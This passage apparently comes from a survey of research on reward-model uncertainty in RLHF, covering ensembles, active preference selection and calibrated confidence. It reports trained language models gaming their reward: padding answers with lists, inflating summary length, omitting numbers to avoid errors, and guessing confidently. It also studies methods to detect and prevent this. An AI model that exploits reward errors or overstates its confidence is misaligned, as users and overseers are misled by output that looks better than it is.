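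The best-of-n sampling experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Taking the ensemble's lowest reward or penalizing variance produced no visible over-optimization, but averaging the rewards led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough for them, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

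With noisy labels, the variance between members also grew during training, to about 2.5 times its starting level when the language model was trained on the average reward, but to only about 1.2 times when the reward included a variance penalty. This is good evidence that models from one base disagree about some of the outputs that optimization exploits, because the penalty lowers the reward only where members disagree.

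But the labels in this test came from a neural network, with errors added at random. Random errors don't consistently favor long or confident answers, while human raters may.

### Different pretraining seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly tested the cause Gleave and Irving had proposed, using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

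The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, for example, they agreed with people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best. When one model chose an answer, others with the same pretraining seed also rated that answer too highly, compared with models with different pretraining seeds. This gap remained at the largest size.

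Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles whose members differed only in their tuning seeds. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, outputs chosen with the pretraining-seed ensembles beat the starting model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the tuning-seed ensembles and 85.3% for the average single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the pretraining-seed ensembles again did better and showed signs of over-optimization least often.

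These results support Gleave and Irving's explanation, but the gain is modest. The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimization when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. A judge that shares training data with the reward models can therefore make them look better than they are.

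They also found habits that the ensembles didn't prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half its answers in the form of lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but far shorter ones than the trained model wrote.
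- A model trained to write factually correct summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

Different base models are unlikely to fix the second habit, because the preference data favors length, just as the skin lesion data favored relying on ink marks. The lists are harder to explain, since the data showed no preference for them. When used alone, only three of the five reward models pushed the share of lists to about half, but the ensemble did too. The ensemble averaged its members' rewards, so penalizing disagreement among them might have reduced this habit.

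### Why optimization finds shared errors

Suppose three reward models score three answers, and the true rewards are 2, 0 and 1.

| Answer | True reward | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 2 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Off topic | 0 | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Padded with a list | 1 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

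The first reward model alone would choose the off-topic answer. Both cautious methods rank that answer last, but all the ensemble methods choose the padded one, because the models overrate it by the same amount. Once a penalty removes the gain from exploiting one model's errors, the only way left to earn undeserved reward is to exploit an error that all the models share.

The problem grows as more answers are searched. If 12,500 answers are equally good and a single reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the model will overrate the answer it ranks highest by about 3.9 points on average. Averaging five models would reduce this to 1.7 points if their errors were independent, but only to 3.6 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

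Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two predictions but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves a language model's outputs away from that boundary, toward regions where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. The researchers expect Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks to have this weakness too, because neither method measures how far an output is from the training data.

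### Confident mistakes in newer models

The reward models in these early studies were small by current standards. *RewardUQ* used Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to compare four methods: 20 small output networks on a frozen model, eight LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. The models were trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested on the RewardBench benchmark.

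The comparison includes a confident-and-wrong rate, which is the share of all tested answer pairs for which a method's prediction is both confident and wrong. Each method gives every answer a range of rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. For instance, if one answer's range is 1.1 to 1.9 and the other's is −0.2 to 0.6, the method's confident prediction is that people will prefer the first. If they prefer the second, the pair counts toward the rate.

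The rate of confident errors can fall even as a larger share of errors come without a warning. Suppose a small model is wrong on 20% of pairs and confidently wrong on 8%, while a larger one is wrong on 10% and confidently wrong on 6%. The larger model has the lower rate, but it is confident in 60% of its errors, compared with 40% for the smaller model. *RewardUQ* therefore also uses a score that weighs confidence among right predictions against confidence among wrong ones.

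The Bayesian head scored best in most settings but fell behind the 20 output networks when the training data was UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. Starting from a reward-tuned model, trained on about 26 million preference pairs, helped more consistently. The gains from larger models shrank as size increased. *RewardUQ* attributes this to greater overconfidence, since the rate of confident right answers rose faster than the rate of confident wrong ones fell.

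Starting from a reward-tuned model makes predictions more accurate, but it may also give every ensemble member the same learned preferences, including wrong ones. *RewardUQ* does not test whether this happens under optimization, because it deliberately left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates on their own.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tested uncertainty estimates on fixed data. All its methods started from the same reward-tuned model and predicted ratings of answers. On the HelpSteer dataset, an ensemble had an average squared error of 0.433 on the half of the test answers it was most certain about. A model without uncertainty estimates had an average squared error of 0.611 on a random half.

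Much of the ensemble's gain came from choosing easier cases. The share of rating variance that the predictions explained rose only from 36% to 40%. Together, these figures imply that the ratings had a variance of about 0.72 in the ensemble's chosen half and 0.95 in the random half, so the chosen half would have been easier for any model to predict.

Pan and colleagues' own method, which predicts a range of ratings and adjusts the range's width using held-out data, had lower errors than the ensemble on all three datasets. They also claim in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for predicting ratings. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when training shifts the language model's outputs away from the held-out data.

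### Training against the penalty in 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained language models against an ensemble with a variance penalty. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning and their own method, SignCert-PO. Each percentage is the share of outputs that a gold model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger language models, preferred to a human-written reference.

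| Task and language model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Ensemble with penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
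| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training every time on summaries. It did better on general instructions, but mainly because ordinary training made the models worse than before, while the ensemble left them about where they had started.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles. Ono and colleagues used three reward models, each smaller than the single one, to keep the total size similar, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four members. Four of the six ensemble results also come from single training runs. However, using larger members didn't improve the worst result, for Pythia 1B, so size alone doesn't explain it. At least, Coste and colleagues' success doesn't carry over to every setup.

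SignCert-PO needs only one reward model. During training, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Let A be the difference between an answer's reward and that average, and let d be the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. The smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the sign of A is

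Δ = |A| / d.

The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. If A is 2, d is 4 and ε is 0.25, then Δ is 0.5 and the answer keeps half its effect. If A is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, Δ is 0.125 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the answer less likely instead of more likely.

SignCert-PO worked well in the tests, although another method did better on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B. But SignCert-PO doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. An answer that the reward model overrates by a wide margin has a large A, so it can keep nearly all its effect. With a very small KL penalty, quality collapsed under SignCert-PO as it did under ordinary training.

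### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

If reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, a warning has to come from something other than their rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes outputs whose features are far from those of outputs the language model produced before reinforcement learning. It scales the distance in each direction by how much the original outputs varied in that direction. For example, if the original outputs' lengths had a standard deviation of 20 words, an answer 60 words longer than average would be three standard deviations away, even if every reward model gave it a high reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n sampling by subtracting from each reward an uncertainty estimate meant to be high for unusual answers.

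Such a penalty could have limited the growth in lists and summary length that Eisenstein and colleagues saw. But it discourages answers that are unusual because they are better, and it depends on features from the same base model. It can't correct an error on ordinary outputs, since those are close to the original ones by definition.

Subspace inference produces many different reward models with less computation, but Zhou and Biyik tested it mainly on networks with two layers of 64 units, in simulated control tasks. The models were better calibrated than most alternatives, but agents trained on their rewards did no better than those trained on the other methods' rewards. This result is little evidence about penalties, because the agents were trained on the average reward without using the spread. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as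 language models.

### Separating the base model from the data

When reward models give an output very different centered rewards, that is a reason to distrust the reward, since the models can't all be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the reward is correct, and it becomes even weaker as a language model is trained to score highly. An engineer can use the spread to pick outputs for people to check, but agreement among the reward models isn't a good reason to skip checking an output.

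It remains unclear how much of the agreement comes from the base model and how much from the preference data. Researchers could find out by building four ensembles, each with the same number of members and all members the same size. The first would use one base model and one set of preference data, and vary only the tuning seed. The second would use different pretraining seeds, and the third different model families. The fourth would use one base model but tune each member on preferences collected separately, from different raters given different instructions.

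Researchers would train a language model against each ensemble, with and without a penalty on the spread. At several points during training, people would compare pairs of the model's outputs. The researchers would then measure how often the spread was higher for a pair the ensemble judged wrongly than for one it judged correctly. People should make the comparisons because a gold reward model could share the ensemble's mistaken preferences.

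If the spread stopped identifying errors in the first ensemble but still identified them in the second and third, the shared base model would be the main cause. If it still identified them only in the fourth, the cause would be the shared preference data, and pretraining more base models would waste compute. To check that the penalty does more than slow training down, the researchers would also need to compare language models that had moved equally far from their starting point. If people rated the outputs no higher with the penalty than without it, an ordinary KL penalty would work as well and need only one reward model.

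## Does asking about uncertain cases beat asking at random?

If the spread of an ensemble's rewards shows which outputs people should check, it should also show which comparisons are worth labeling. Random selection uses many labels on questions that earlier labels have already answered. A learner that can identify what it has not yet learned, and use the same number of labels there, should end up with a better model. Gleave and Irving's ensemble did not beat random selection in 2022, but researchers have since repeated the test with newer models and other selection rules.

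Comparing a learner's questions with random ones is only an indirect test of whether its doubts are accurate. A failure may be due to the selection rule or the pool of comparisons, as it may have been with Gleave and Irving's ensemble, and a rule can beat random selection for reasons unrelated to doubt. The possible gain also depends on how rare the missing cases are. If one tank picture in 100 shows an American tank in sunshine, 100 random labels have a 63% chance of including at least one. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is 1%, and a learner that searches for such pictures has a large advantage.

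### Twenty times the cost, no consistent gain

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection of answer pairs with an active selector in online DPO, where the model in training writes the answers and a judge compares them. The study used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and six automated judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5. Its main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

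Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model. With the largest model and three GPT-5 judges, its win rate was 53–58%, compared with 49–52% for active selection, which left the model about as good as it was before training. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active selector and 9 seconds without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs only small adjustments and that its own answers already make good training material, so random selection provides enough variety with very little computation.

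Active selection's one apparent benefit was helping to prevent collapse, in which a model loses general abilities while its win rate stays high. In one collapsed run of Gemma 2B, answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness with random selection, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, its accuracy changed by less than half a point.

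These averages cover only three runs each, and the spread in the first suggests that one run lost about 28 points while the other two lost almost nothing. The protection also didn't extend to every task. On general instructions, Gemma 2B lost more than 9 points with either method under one judge. In one setting, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9 points on average with active selection but gained one point with random selection.

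The study is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty because its selector didn't measure it. The selector first ranked prompts by the entropy of the model's output. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would do, even if the model has learned exactly what the user wants. From the top prompts, the selector then took the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, where the model already strongly favors one response. At a difference of 4, the model predicts the winner with 98% confidence, and if that confidence is justified, the label provides at most 0.13 bits of information. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selector and that others might do better.

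### Choosing among answers from 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) did use a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model estimated each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule then chose two of the 30 answers to each prompt, and a large language model judged which was better. The ensemble trained on these judgments after each batch of 64 prompts.

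The team compared several rules:

- InfoMax selects for pure uncertainty. It picks the pair for which the predicted chance of winning has the widest range.
- Double Thompson sampling looks for the best answers. It draws a random reward from each answer's range and takes the answer with the highest draw, then repeats this to find a second answer.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the answer with the highest draw and, from a second set of draws, the answer with the lowest. This favors pairs with a large expected difference in quality.
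- DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It uses neither uncertainty nor a judge.

Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO on each resulting dataset and tested it on math, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The gains below are relative to the untrained model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average scores for preferred and rejected answers, which it scored from 1 to 5.

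| Selection rule | Quality gap | Gain on the four tests | Gain on the reward benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Pure uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best answers (double Thompson sampling) | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (double reversed) | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Fixed large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 1.62 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

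On the four tests, selecting purely by uncertainty produced about a third of the gain from random selection. On the reward benchmark, it scored 0.019 higher than random selection, just under the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. They repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts. On the reward benchmark, uncertainty selection beat random selection by 0.021 and 0.031 with two of these sets and lost by 0.054 with the third, so the two methods were nearly equal on average. On the four tests, uncertainty selection did worse than random selection with every set of prompts.

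Training on between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs with a large expected quality gap produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage of these pairs on the reward benchmark is less certain, because five reruns of the double reversed rule averaged 0.277, about the same as the single result for random selection.

The results also depended heavily on the training method. With SimPO and IPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection gained 0.166 and 0.123, not far behind the 0.181 and 0.158 of the double reversed rule. Pure uncertainty gained only 0.013 with SimPO, and with IPO it cut the model's math score from 75.8% to 0.1%.

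### Why resolving doubt can teach little

A label can settle an uncertain comparison without improving a language model much. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, while the model's implicit rewards predict a probability of q. Averaged over possible labels, the DPO training step that favors A over B is proportional to p − q. At the start of training, q is 50% for every pair, so the average step is nine times as large for a pair with p = 95% (a gap of 45 points) as for a pair with p = 55% (a gap of 5 points). When people are almost evenly split, their labels mostly cancel out, and any single label is largely noise.

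Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, prove a related limit on the size of a whole prompt's DPO training step. They take pairs of the model's answers to the prompt and calculate the variance of the predicted preference probabilities. This variance is 0 if every pair is a tie and can't exceed 0.25. The limit is proportional to the cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by eight halves the limit.

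Guo and colleagues found that training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.2 to 3.4 points compared with a random half. Training on the top 10% of prompts from a larger dataset also produced a better model than training on the full dataset, but they didn't report results for a random 10%. Their variance comes from a single reward model and measures how much the answers differ in quality, so it can be high even when the reward model ranks the answers with complete confidence.

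Cases of epistemic doubt can still be good training examples. When one hypothesis gives an answer an 88% chance of winning and another gives it 12%, as in the earlier example of accuracy and length, p is 38 points from 50% whichever is right, so the label provides both information and a strong push.

InfoMax probably found few such comparisons, because its formula gives higher scores to near ties. Suppose the ensemble's estimated difference between two rewards could be off by 1 in either direction. If the estimated difference is 0, the chance of winning ranges from 27% to 73%, a width of 46 points. If it is 3, the chance ranges from 88% to 98%, a width of 10 points. InfoMax ranks the first pair higher, although the reward estimates are equally uncertain.

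InfoMax also tended to choose answers from small, older models. Melikidze and colleagues think this happened because large models reliably wrote good answers, while small ones sometimes did well and often failed. The preferred answers in InfoMax's pairs scored only 3.67 on average, compared with 4.52 for random pairs. The language model therefore learned mostly to favor one mediocre answer over another. A reward model can make better use of such pairs, since it has to score mediocre answers as well as good ones.

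### Where active selection has helped

The evidence for active selection looked stronger after *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues chose comparisons by double Thompson sampling, using an epistemic neural network to estimate uncertainty. They reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive collection needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that double Thompson sampling favors comparisons between better answers, so it doesn't select for uncertainty alone.

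The same rule did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. One likely reason is that, with 30 models answering each prompt, many of the answers were excellent. Double Thompson sampling chose pairs that averaged 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5. Such comparisons can help a system that has to pick the best of several good answers, but a new model can't learn from them what a bad answer looks like.

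In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that near ties are the most informative comparisons, because their goal is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The first range runs from 1 to 5, so it is already clear which answer is better. The second runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so either answer could be better. Many standard methods would choose the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty and selects the pair with the higher result. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so the rule selects the second.

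They prove that this can save many labels. In one example with d separate comparisons, all have a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. A method that only reduces uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it keeps asking about every comparison until the hardest is settled. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

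On a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. The reward models also picked better answers from sets of eight, although some differences were within the margin of error. But Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and their theory assumes that the true reward function is one the reward model can represent. They also don't establish how much a better reward model would improve a language model trained on it. Ranking near ties correctly may not improve it much, since the worse of two similar answers is only slightly worse.

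Zhou and Biyik's subspace method also learned faster with active queries than with random ones in simulated control tasks. They allowed only 60 queries per task, and a program generated the labels from the true reward. They compared three selection rules across five ways of estimating uncertainty, and only expected information gain matched or beat random selection with all five. None of the methods predicted the labels well when they came from a crowd with differing preferences.

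Active selection has had its best results when labels are very scarce, the reward model is small or mostly frozen, and researchers evaluate the reward model itself. It is uncertain how well these results carry over to large networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods based on optimal design often use a simplified local approximation of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

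The gains could be smaller with human raters. The 2023 survey warns that the most informative queries, such as a choice between a very bad attempt at a task and an irrelevant one, may be hard for people to answer. Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. used automated judges, which don't get tired or confused the way people do.

### Saving labels and warning of gaps

Studies of active selection often treat two goals as one, though a method can be good at one and bad at the other. The first goal is to get the best average performance from a limited number of labels. The second is to warn people about cases where the training data doesn't settle what the system should do.

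DeltaQwen had the largest gain on the four tests without estimating any uncertainty, so it saves labels but can't warn when feedback is too thin to trust. InfoMax may be useful for such warnings but poor at saving labels. If Melikidze and colleagues are right that small models' answers were the hardest to predict, the ensemble's high uncertainty about those answers was justified, even though they made poor training data.

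Average scores can also hide the value of a warning. Suppose a gap affects one request in 10,000, and the model gets every such request wrong. A method that found and fixed the gap would raise the model's average score by 0.0001, one eightieth of the 0.008 difference that Melikidze and colleagues require for significance on the four tests. But if each of those errors caused a car crash, the warning would matter far more than a better chat score.

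Researchers could test warnings directly by creating a gap in the training data themselves. For example, they could take a large set of human comparisons, remove every one in which the shorter answer was more accurate, and train an ensemble on the rest. They would then test the ensemble on three groups of new comparisons: the kind they removed, the kind they kept, and near ties that divided several raters. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty would be high only for the first group. A measure that was also high for near ties would not separate missing data from disagreement among raters.

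The researchers should make the removed kind of comparison rare in the test and limit how many warnings the system can give. If 100 of 100,000 comparisons depended on the gap and the system could flag 1,000, flagging at random would catch about one of the 100. The researchers should also repeat the test with other missing features, including some that the base model represents poorly, because a gap that is easy to create may also be easy to detect.

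Finally, they would add a few hundred labels of the missing kind to one copy of the training set and the same number of ordinary labels to another. The warnings should mostly disappear with the first copy and persist with the second. If the warnings faded equally with both, the ensemble would be reacting to the amount of training data rather than to what was missing from it.

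## Do reports of uncertainty survive training that rewards answers?

An ensemble's warnings come from comparing models, but a language model learns to say "I am 60% sure" through the same training that shapes its answers. The supervision can leave that report as underdetermined as the behavior it describes. For example, the tank classifier is right on every training picture, so training never teaches it to report doubt about an American tank in sunshine.

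Training can also discourage models from reporting uncertainty. Some methods reward a model for asking clarifying questions, but most tests and many training rewards give credit only for right answers.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

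Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns zero, then an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model abstain when its confidence is below t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t).

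| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's rule again. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + k, where k is the penalty for an error. With no penalty, asking a person for help scores no better than making a mistake.

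Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know" or a request for clarification. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric that can give partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose instead adding a penalty for wrong answers to the existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. An auditor could then raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more often.

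A benchmark affects a model only indirectly, through developers who want a high score. Scoring affects the model more directly in reinforcement learning on math or factual questions, where the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

### What post-training does to calibration

Before any training that rewards answers, a base model learns to predict text, and this favors calibration. If the model gives its most likely answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would lower its training loss, so training tends to remove the excess. A calibrated model still makes errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that such facts follow no pattern and that each has many plausible wrong answers.

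Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, doesn't preserve this calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same effect in more recent open models. It compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On multiple-choice questions, tuning and the chat format together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 points to 22. Tuning itself accounted for 13 of the 16 added points.

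These figures use the probabilities the models gave to each option. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state a percentage instead, the average gap was 39 points for base models and 61 for tuned ones. These gaps are so large partly because the models had to rate all four options separately. A model that gives every option 90% is off by 65 points, because only 25% of the options are correct.

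Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining. But lowering every confidence score improves calibration in any overconfident model, and it doesn't by itself help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

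Reward models may be part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding that they often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are right. Reasoning can also disturb calibration, even without post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated when they answered math questions immediately, but not when they reasoned first. This is likely because a model settles on an answer while reasoning, so almost no other continuation is plausible by the time it writes the answer.

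Results for the leading commercial models are mixed:

- In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average gaps of 12 or 13 points. GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point at its highest confidence level, but by 50 points at its worst level. For Gemini 3.1, the worst gap was 75 points.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated of the models it tested and was underconfident on all four types of question. Two models did better than the human tester.
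- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but the first was right 97% of the time and the second 84%. On harder questions about a folder of financial documents, Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

Such tests show that post-training doesn't have to leave models overconfident, but they can't show how much it changed these models because developers don't release the base versions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training usually does leave models overconfident because developers optimize what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

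### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead include the stated confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome a, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their reward is

a − (q − a)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

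p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most by reporting its actual chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.49 if it reports 70% confidence and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

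The reward needs both parts. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When the reward also includes the correctness point, this trick scores 0, which is never more than an honest attempt scores.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score, but not every proper rule works here. If the developer replaces the Brier term with the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

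Some other rewards that look reasonable aren't proper. If the reward used the absolute difference instead of the square, a model that is right 60% of the time would do best by claiming 100% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recent methods aren't proper, including one that uses the absolute difference from a smoothed measure of accuracy.

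Damani and colleagues used their reward, RLCR, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They then tested it on six other datasets. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in points. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with 50% being no better than random.

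| Method | Gap, HotpotQA | Gap, unfamiliar tasks | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Discrimination, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53 | 40 | 54% | 54% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37 | 46 | 50% | 50% |
| Same, plus a separate classifier | 7 | 24 | 66% | 58% |
| Same, plus a linear probe | 10 | 38 | 55% | 53% |
| RLCR | 3 | 21 | 69% | 68% |

RLCR was almost as accurate as the right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA (62.1% compared with 63.0%) and slightly better on unfamiliar tasks. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without the analysis.

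The 3-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 62% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by saying "62%" after every answer. That model's Brier score would be 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. RLCR's discrimination of 69% is useful for choosing which answers to check, but many errors would still rank among the more confident answers. On unfamiliar tasks the gap was 21 points, equivalent to claiming 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

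Training on math had a similar effect. The gap on unfamiliar tasks was 49 points with the right-or-wrong reward and 25 with RLCR. Showing the model examples of good uncertainty analysis before RLCR reduced the gap to 18, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 51% to 44%.

Later methods keep the basic idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give a distribution over several answers. A distribution could help when a question has more than one valid answer, which makes a single confidence number hard to interpret.

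### When there is no answer to score against

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing whether the answer was right. In HotpotQA, the researchers had the correct answers even for questions whose evidence they had removed, but correct answers are missing when supervision is thin.

A developer could replace "right" with "the person prefers this answer" and reward the model for predicting people's choices. In the earlier example of accuracy and length, a model that predicts 88% for every training pair gets the best possible average Brier score, regardless of what it would predict for the kind of pair that nobody compared.

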